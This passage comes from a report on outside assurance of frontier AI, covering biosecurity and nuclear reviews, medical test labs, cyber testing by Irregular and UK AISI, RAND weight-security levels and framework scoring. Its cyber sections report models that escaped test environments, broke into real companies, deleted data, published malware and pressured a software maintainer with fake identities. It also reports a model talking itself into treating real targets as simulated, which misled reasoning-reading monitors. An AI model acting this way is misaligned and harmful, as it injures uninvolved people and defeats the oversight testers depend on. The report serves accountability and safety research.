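Anthropic's terms are more restrictive. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter, on chemical and biological weapons, of the company's August 2026 risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. It published a pilot review of the previous report. According to CNA, Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

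The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this chapter the most serious part of the report, ahead of the higher estimate of misalignment risk that most of the press covered. The filters were off for eleven months. A virologist can judge whether a given answer in those chats would have helped an attacker, but finding any such answers among 133 million chats requires access to the logs and to the staff who ran the filters. A review confined to one chapter may not include that access.

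Secrecy is easier to defend in tests of biological risk than in METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, where Anthropic removed details that might have helped its competitors. A list of the virology problems a model solves best could help someone cause an epidemic, and nobody can withdraw it once it is public. The public has as much interest as the developer in keeping such a list private.

Only particular details of a review would be dangerous to publish, but Anthropic's right of approval covers the entire review. SecureBio could report that the company's argument was weak, or that it had not received the records it needed, without mentioning any pathogens. SecureBio already has a procedure for hazardous material, which includes consulting academics, civil society groups and governments. A company that also wants to approve the conclusions needs a reason other than biosecurity.

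Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, even when it is justified. FrontierMath had a faulty answer key, although mathematicians can discuss their problems far more freely than virologists can. If a private virology test contains a wrong answer, only a few people can notice, and many of them may have helped to write the test. Sharing the questions in confidence with a second team of specialists would help catch such errors.

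### Nuclear tests with government experts

In biology, most of the relevant knowledge is in the open scientific literature, so a non-profit can hire people who have it. Much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified. Anthropic's staff are not allowed to see it, so even with complete access to Claude, they could not tell whether its answers about weapon design were right.

Anthropic therefore went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. Its experts began testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. Anthropic placed a version of the model on a top-secret computer system, where the experts could ask questions too sensitive for an ordinary chatbot. Assessors usually go to the developer for access, but here the developer had to bring its model to the assessor because the assessor's knowledge was secret.

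Anthropic and NNSA then built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that Anthropic's engineers could work with, so they could build the classifier without learning the secrets behind the list. In August 2025 Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in early tests on invented conversations. In real use, nearly all questions about nuclear subjects come from students, patients, engineers and curious people, so even a low false alarm rate could produce far more false alarms than correct warnings.

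NNSA has expertise that no private assessor can match, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic for income. But outsiders have learned almost nothing about what Claude could do in the classified tests. They have to trust a government agency that can't show its evidence and a company that may not be allowed to see all of it. NNSA also helped design the classifier, so a different team of cleared experts should judge how well it works.

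### The medical laboratories that did not open as planned

In medicine, the knowledge is mostly public, but patient data is hard to obtain. A program that predicts which patients will deteriorate may work well in the hospital where it was trained and badly in another where patients are older or nurses record symptoms differently. To test for this, an assessor needs patient records from several hospitals, which privacy law protects, and clinicians who understand the prediction.

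The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, planned a national network of "assurance laboratories" to do this. Developers would submit their products, and a laboratory with suitable data would test them and report how well they worked for different groups of patients. Health officials from the Biden administration helped write the proposal, which appeared in a medical journal at the end of 2023. CHAI later drafted rules for certifying the laboratories.

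The plan met opposition over who would carry it out. The hospitals with the best data and experts were often developing AI themselves or working with large technology companies. Republicans in Congress objected that established firms could end up judging their smaller rivals. Federal officials gave up their seats on CHAI's board in 2024, and the health department under President Trump later made clear that it did not support the group.

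The national network did not develop as planned. CHAI put more of its effort into standard summaries of what a product does and how its developer tested it, and in 2025 it issued guidance on the use of AI with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The summaries and guidance can help a hospital ask better questions before it buys a product, but the hospital still has to rely on the developer's results or run its own test, often without the data or staff to do it well.

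## Cyber-capability testers, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute

Medical testers struggle to get patient records, but cybersecurity testers can build the computer networks they need. They give a network known weaknesses, tell a model to break in and see whether it does, so nobody has to judge whether an attack would have worked. In 2026, though, models in several of these tests attacked real computers whose owners didn't know about the tests.

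Irregular, a private company in Tel Aviv, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both measure what AI models could do to other people's computer systems. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs, and investors valued it at $450 million in 2025. Estimates of its staff range from about 35 to 45. Irregular calls the model developers its customers, and it usually has two or three days to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. AISI is a taxpayer-funded part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

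### Cyber ranges and what ten attempts can show

The simpler kind of test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of data. Most of these challenges test one skill at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model has to combine many skills, as a real attacker would. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that ends with the attacker in full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

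In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed "Cooling Tower", a range based on industrial control systems that no model had solved before.

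One success shows that a model can finish a range, but ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often it will. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% after 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 26% to 88% after 6. Two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The improvement from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence by itself that the newer checkpoint was better, though its success on Cooling Tower also suggests that it was.

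The uncertainty matters because an attacker can try again. Five attempts would give about a 30% chance of at least one success if the success rate is 7%, and near certainty if it is 65%. But on a real network, a failed attempt might alert someone. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Performance was still improving when the model reached its limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with a larger token budget might do better.

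### Why testers switch off safeguards

Developers' public products usually include classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. As with refusals in virology tests, a blocked request doesn't show what the model could have done, so testers ask developers to turn the classifiers off. Turning them off doesn't necessarily give testers a helpful-only model. In Anthropic's tests with Irregular, the models still had their safety training, which may have limited their performance.

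Once the classifiers are off, isolation is the main protection for people outside the test. The safest setup is a network with no internet access, on machines separate from the tester's other systems. Some tests are less realistic without internet access, because real attackers use it to find tools and information. For those tests, the tester can allow a short list of connections and block the rest. Someone has to check every route out of the network before a run begins, and live monitoring has to be able to stop a model that goes beyond the test's limits. The model also needs clear instructions about which systems it may attack, and a task it can complete within them.

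### The break-ins during Irregular's tests

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its past cyber evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and that Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. In these incidents, Claude models had broken into real organisations, and all three involved test environments run by Irregular.

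Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. Irregular's environment did have access, and neither company noticed the contradiction. Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a company that had the same name as a fictional target, where it downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

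Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on 27 July and began contacting the victims the same day. The two victims it initially reached had not noticed the break-ins. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth break-in that its search had missed, from January 2026 and involving the same testing partner. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious (Anthropic, 2026).

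Other developers had similar cases. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. Irregular also told Meta that a Meta model had attacked an outside service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) cites a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the victim's internal systems. Google confirmed only in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May.

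Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, and it says that all four companies' disclosures stem from the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that this makes the affair more about managing a supplier than about the abilities of four different models. That argument holds for how the models got out, but less so for what they did next. Anthropic, too, had called its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures in July, but by September it had concluded that Mythos 5 had explained away plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time.

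### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the fictional company whose name matched a real web domain. Irregular normally checks for such matches, but its first review missed this one because the domain was not widely known. The models' instructions included the correct addresses inside the simulated network, but a few models still went to the real site. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also says logs from cyber tests are hard to monitor because ordinary tools flag permitted attacks as well as forbidden ones.

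These points explain why the incidents were hard to spot, but they don't excuse the open connection. A firm that runs thousands of simulations before each release will probably encounter even a very rare fault eventually. And a monitor can detect traffic leaving a network that is supposed to be closed, even if it can't distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one.

Irregular says the internet access was unintentional, but a source told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026) that it was there to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If the source is right, checking for open connections would not have been enough, because Irregular's staff might have found this one and considered it normal. Both companies would also have needed to approve the same written description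 of the test.

Irregular also traces the disclosures to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that several incidents with a shared cause are still several incidents. He also complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader" (The Record, *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total, and it had earlier declined to tell The Record whether other clients had been affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

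The post appeared in August, weeks before Google's confirmation, although its summary said publication had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly. A later passage mentions giving only "some of the relevant parties" time to finish their disclosures, which fits the dates better. A reader who relied on the summary would have thought the list of affected developers was complete.

### AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions

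In late July, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. It was working without a partner and had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

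In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases the outcome had been close and had depended on human vigilance.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI then alerted GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify users. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day, naming both models.

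The report attributes the behaviour to AISI's choices as well as to the models. The instructions specified which networks the agents could attack but not how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed, so flawed instructions don't fully explain the behaviour. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

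Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would do so elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so a single decision may have influenced several runs.

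AISI's researchers later recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, on poor grounds, that the targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models also behaved this way, but to a lesser degree.

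### What the results imply about public products

AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that the public can't buy. Sol acted outside the test's limits in one of its 35 runs, far less often than Mythos 5. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

The rate of one run in 35 can't be applied to ordinary sessions with Sol, because the public version has safeguards that the tested one lacked and few users ask it to break into a network. But the results imply that the public depends heavily on those safeguards, since neither model reliably stayed within its limits without them. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked the three break-ins it studied in depth. That was the company's own check on only three cases, and it doesn't cover users who deliberately try to get past the classifiers.

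A model might also be more willing to attack when it believes it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss harmful behaviour for that reason. Mythos 5 concluded that the real internet was a simulation, so this belief does little to protect other people.

### What an assessor owes to people outside the test

The victims of these break-ins had no contract with the testers or developers and never agreed to take part. A tester that asks for a model without its usual safeguards takes on at least a moral duty of care towards them. The legal position is less clear. The Record notes that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. It also reports that none of the companies had said whether regulators knew or whether victims were considering legal action.

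| Test | Internet access | Who found the problem | Who told the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in Irregular's environments | Open, although Anthropic's instructions said there was none | Anthropic, up to seven months later | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's models in Irregular's environments | Open because of the same issue, according to Irregular | Irregular told the developers in late July | Irregular says it ensured that they were told |
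| Several developers' models in AISI's ranges | Opened deliberately by AISI, with no clear rules on its use | AISI, within about three days | AISI, with help from GitHub |

Neither tester contained the models properly or watched them closely enough. AISI caught the problem much sooner, although it relied on its general security system and had no live monitoring of the test. Irregular acted quickly once it knew, telling OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, but a client had to discover the problem first. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec told The Record that watching what models do is "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

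Both organizations have changed their procedures. Irregular disabled the affected test, set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and plans to check fictional names again before each run. It also promised a white paper on safe testing. AISI is adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It no longer provides open internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

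The developers are also partly responsible, since they supply the models and approve the tests. Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic also tested its new monitors on the old incidents. The live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Testers therefore need some monitoring that doesn't depend on the model's own account, such as a record of which outside addresses the model contacted.

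Clients also have an interest in such records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that a client should be able to find out, months later, whether its tests used a faulty setup. A faulty setup affects the results as well as the victims. If a model spent hours attacking the wrong company, its score may be a poor measure of how it would have done against the intended target.

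### Government institutes and private firms

Irregular depends on developers for business, and it let them comment publicly first. Security testers normally keep clients' findings confidential, but the public learned about one problem in stages over seven weeks. AISI doesn't need a fee from the companies whose models it tests, and it published a detailed account of an embarrassing failure within a week. However, it had a reason to be open, because GitHub and its users already knew some of what had happened.

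A government institute can also draw on secret knowledge. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. People who know how hostile states break into networks can judge whether a range resembles a real target, much as US nuclear experts could judge Claude's answers about weapons. Outsiders can't tell how much of this knowledge AISI uses in its ranges.

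AISI may not need a developer's money, but it has no legal power to demand a model, so it can test one before release, or have the classifiers turned off, only if the developer agrees. Ministers also control its budget and priorities. In February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A later government could narrow its work again, or stop paying for it.

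The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI tests models for national security risks, including cyberattacks, under voluntary agreements with developers. The administration also asked it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI therefore has a political reason to be lenient with the companies it assesses, even though they don't pay it.

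In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download the models. The US government has an obvious interest in such a finding, but other researchers can check it by testing the same models. They can't check AISI's results for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol unless the developers switch off the classifiers for them too.

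## Assessing whether model weights can be stolen

Unlike the tests that Irregular and AISI run, an assessment of whether a model's weights could be stolen covers the developer's own network, buildings, staff and suppliers. It requires penetration testers and people trained in counter-intelligence, who know how foreign agencies recruit a company's employees or get their own people hired there.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, supplies the usual vocabulary for this work. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, including 14 senior staff at frontier developers. A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and could run a model of that period for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The defender's one natural advantage is that the files are enormous and therefore hard to copy unnoticed.

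RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights in nine categories, ranging from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. Strong defences in one category don't make up for weak ones in another, so an assessor who has examined only network security can't conclude that the weights are safe.

### The five security levels

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attacker a system should be able to stop. The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

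| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in most of their standard operations | 4 |
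| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | 8 |

Each level also has a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures a system at that level would need. The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company could therefore have every SL4 measure in place and still not be safe from an SL4 attacker. RAND describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach.

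Even a system that meets its security level will probably stop most attacks but not all of them. Twenty independent operations, each with a 5% chance of success, would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, though not all against the same target.

### How the levels have been used since 2024

Some developers cite RAND's security levels in their frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promised, once its models reached certain capabilities, to adopt measures based on RAND's recommendations that would make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The study scored the framework 0% for measurable security thresholds because the framework had none. An assessor would have to decide what "extremely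 difficult" means before judging whether the company had kept such a promise.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, is trying to turn the highest level into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft, adds requirements to the US government's main catalogue of security controls. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, a budget of up to $1 billion, several years and expertise well ahead of anything public. The most important models would sit on a network with no outside connections, and a physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights even if other defences failed. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare.

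The draft adapts American rules for secure government facilities, but it has the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredit the building. This is an important gap for third-party assurance, because the company is checking its own claim to withstand the world's most capable spies. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for contributing, which shows interest at both companies but doesn't mean that either is close to SL5.

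RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the techniques and know-how behind a model, with 44 routes of attack and another five levels. An employee can give away a technique in a short conversation, so limits on outgoing data protect techniques much less than they protect weights. Even a very good assessment of weight security is weak evidence of whether a rival could steal the methods for building a similar model.

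### What an assessor would have to see at SL3

SL3 is a sensible level to work through because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders. An assessor would first need to find every copy of the weights. Copies can be in use for training, research, internal work and the public service, and sometimes at another organisation that runs the model itself. At SL3, the company keeps them in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't simply make another copy.

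Next, the assessor establishes who can access the weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. An assessor would compare the official access list with the permissions people actually have, including administrators and anyone who has changed jobs. At least two people must approve every change to sensitive code, and the assessor has to check that nobody can bypass this rule, including through an emergency override.

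To judge whether copies of the weights could leave the network, the assessor needs to know how much data each person can take out. One option in the benchmark is to cap total output at less than 1% of the weights' size per year. Another passage suggests allowing each researcher one gigabyte a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. These limits conflict for a one-terabyte model, because the cap allows less than 10 gigabytes a year, while one researcher could take out 12 and all 50 could take out 600. An assessor who checked only the individual quotas could approve a system that fails its main purpose. The assessor should also treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than the file, as RAND advises, because a compressed or partial copy may still work well.

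Checking the hardware requires a site visit. The machines that hold the weights should not also run less secure workloads, and other companies should not share them. Every path from a public space should pass at least two locked doors or guard posts. The benchmark also suggests hourly sweeps for intruders and monthly searches for unauthorised devices. If the developer rents its data centre, the assessor will probably need the owner's cooperation.

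Insider controls are harder to inspect because they depend on how people behave. The company should check the background of every employee and screen those with access to the weights every six months. The assessor would want to see reports of suspicious behaviour and what the company did about them. In almost 40% of US convictions of employees for taking data, someone had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand, according to a Defense Department report that RAND cites. The figure leaves out insiders who were never caught, and they may have given fewer signs.

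Finally, the assessor needs the results of an authorised simulated attack. The benchmark calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding, the system's design and code, employee credentials and any other access it reasonably needs for testing. The team should test each of the two layers of defence separately, and the system fails if either layer does. The assessor needs the full report rather than a summary, because one layer may have failed even if the testers never reached the weights. The assessor also needs a list of what the testers asked for and the company refused.

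### What certificates and tests leave unproved

Companies more often offer narrower evidence. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate states that a company's system for managing information security meets an international standard. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a company's controls. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The company defines the scope of both the certificate and the SOC 2 report, so they may cover the service that handles customers' data but leave out the research computers that hold the weights. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws.

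| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves unproved against a state |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The company has an organised way of finding and managing security risks | Whether the scope includes the weights, and whether the controls could stop an intelligence agency |
| SOC 2 report | The controls had a suitable design and, for Type II, worked during the period | Whether the controls are strong enough and cover every copy |
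| Penetration test | What one team could do within an agreed time and agreed limits | What a team could do with years, secret software flaws or a recruited employee |
| Bug bounty | Some flaws in the systems that outsiders may test | The state of internal systems, buildings and staff, and flaws that finders keep or sell elsewhere |
| Full assessment against SL4 or SL5 | Whether the required measures exist and withstand a matching simulated attack | Whether the measures are sufficient, and whether a spy is already inside |

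RAND's security benchmarks first include outside penetration tests and bug bounties at SL2, while the first level meant to defend against intelligence agencies is SL4. Eight of the 38 ways RAND lists to steal model weights are probably feasible only for state-level attackers, so a tester who imitates a criminal gang may not try any of those eight.

A Type I report cannot show that everyone will stay within an organization's controls. METR had such a report in February 2026, and it may have been right about the design of METR's controls. The next month, attackers stole a key to public models because a researcher had put it on a personal server outside METR's usual systems, and a software fault left the server exposed. According to METR (2026), the attackers used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000.

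The system that METR exposed in May had a flaw that the attackers apparently missed. An independent researcher found the flaw, and METR paid a bounty. Paying for reports helped here, but a state that finds a flaw has a strong reason to keep it secret.

The absence of known breaches at a company is weak evidence that its model weights are secure. Most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

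### What frontier developers have disclosed

By late November 2026, no frontier developer appears to have published a full outside assessment of its weight security against any of the five levels. The closest match on METR's list of published reviews is from 26 March, when METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI was similar. This work is relevant to whether an AI agent could misbehave undetected, which overlaps with the insider problem, but it did not cover buildings, suppliers or recruitment by foreign agencies.

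Anthropic has also worked with Irregular on protecting weights while a model is running. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (18 June 2025) introduced their joint paper on confidential computing, which uses secure enclaves to hide the weights from the rest of the machine. Irregular links the technique to SL4 and SL5. The paper is about design and does not assess Anthropic's defences. Irregular would be an awkward choice to assess any system Anthropic builds from the paper, because it would be reviewing its own work.

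Developers' current levels are therefore mostly guesswork. In a talk called *Security*, the speaker could give only a personal estimate, because this information was "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Any company that allows this does not meet even SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Both can be true if a leak doesn't count as theft, but the distinction matters little once outsiders have the weights.

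Developers have a good reason not to publish a full security assessment, because attackers could use it to find weaknesses. Developers could still disclose the assessor, the date, the security level, the systems covered and whether any layer of defence failed. Once they had fixed the faults, these details would not reveal how to break in.

Another obstacle is the lack of an agreed method for the assessment. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance, and specifications for top-tier simulated attacks ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's twelve authors work at Irregular, which sells both audits and simulated attacks, and Irregular staff helped to design the interviews and workshop.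 The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. Even so, a priority list that potential suppliers helped to write is weaker evidence of demand than one from insurers or governments would be.

### RAND's compliance models

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care. They proposed three ways to make developers meet common standards and a fourth that relies on voluntary cooperation. The ratings below are their own judgements.

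| Model | Who checks | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new federal institute, with inspections and government penetration tests | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | A third-party assessor | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | A third-party auditor, then an industry committee | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
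| Self-regulation with government help | No required outside check | Low | Low | Low |

The first model would need an act of Congress, but it would cover every high-risk developer, and the institute could suspend a company's operations. The second would cover only companies that want to sell to the federal government. Under the third, a company that didn't meet the requirements could lose its certificate, but that would matter only if customers or investors cared about it. Mitch and colleagues note that strict rules could drive companies out of a voluntary scheme, so whoever runs either voluntary model would have a reason to set weaker requirements.

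The second and third models use the same basic checks: incident reports, regular scans for known flaws and a periodic outside audit. None of these simulates an attack by a state. The first model includes government penetration testing, and the fourth makes it available as an optional service. A careful company under self-regulation might therefore face a harder test than a certified one, while a careless company could avoid testing altogether. A certification scheme could fix this by requiring the government test for the most capable AI models.

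### The assessor as a target

An assessor can test how well weights are protected without taking a copy, for example by asking testers to reach a marked dummy file. The assessor will still end up with a list of the developer's weaknesses, which would be very useful to a thief. RAND mentions third-party auditors as a possible way into a company's network. Under its SL3 benchmark, any supplier with access to sensitive material should be as secure as the company it serves, so an assessor with deep access to an SL3 developer needs SL3 security too.

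METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) shows what security measures a small assessor can take. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone present knows the model's real name. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. Staff must log in with strong authentication, and most services also require an approved device. METR tests its security at least once a year.

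Many of the rules deal with accidental disclosure. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy warns them that a meeting's title may appear on a screen outside the room, and that saying METR doesn't have access to a model also reveals information. It also warns about making forecasts on public prediction markets when staff may have inside knowledge of the subject.

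Compartmentalizing information limited the damage in March, because the researcher whose server the attackers entered had no access to sensitive models or data. It worked less well in May, because some outputs from sensitive models had mistakenly been stored in a database meant for less sensitive material, and a flaw in one of METR's public services made them accessible in principle. The attackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. After learning of the campaign, METR shut down nearly all its public services, but it put the faulty one back online a few days later without noticing the flaw.

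METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and paid its security consultants for more simulated attacks. It also plans to hire a full-time security engineer. The SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least two dozen people, which few non-profit assessors could afford.

Assessors could instead hold fewer secrets. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes secure reading rooms like those intelligence agencies use, where visitors hand over their phones and staff regularly search for hidden devices. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site. Both arrangements make the assessor a less attractive target, but they also give the developer more control over the evidence. An assessor whose notes stay in the developer's building may need the developer's permission to reread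 them if the two later disagree about a finding.

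## Governance reviewers and compliance with frontier safety frameworks

Protecting model weights is one of many promises that developers make in their frontier safety frameworks. A company can keep every promise in a weak framework or break the promises in a strong one, so someone has to judge the framework and the company's conduct separately. Anyone can judge the framework because it is public, but a governance reviewer usually needs internal records and frank answers from staff to judge the conduct.

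### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them and had done so. Its 65 criteria come from an earlier paper that adapted risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. They cover identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and governing the company's decisions. The researchers applied every criterion to every company, which produced 780 scores, and published their reasoning for each one.

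Each score is 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A statement that the company "will" do something scores higher than one that it "may". Within each area, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered most important. The four areas count equally towards the total. The table shows the five highest-scoring companies and the lowest-scoring one.

| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
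|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

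Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI depends on the equal weighting. OpenAI did better at identifying and analysing risks, so a reader who thinks understanding risks comes before anything else could reasonably rank OpenAI first.

The bottom row describes a hypothetical company that copied the best answer to every criterion. Its score of 51% is nearly three times the median, which suggests that most companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by adopting what others already do. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted good governance practices that already exist, but that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

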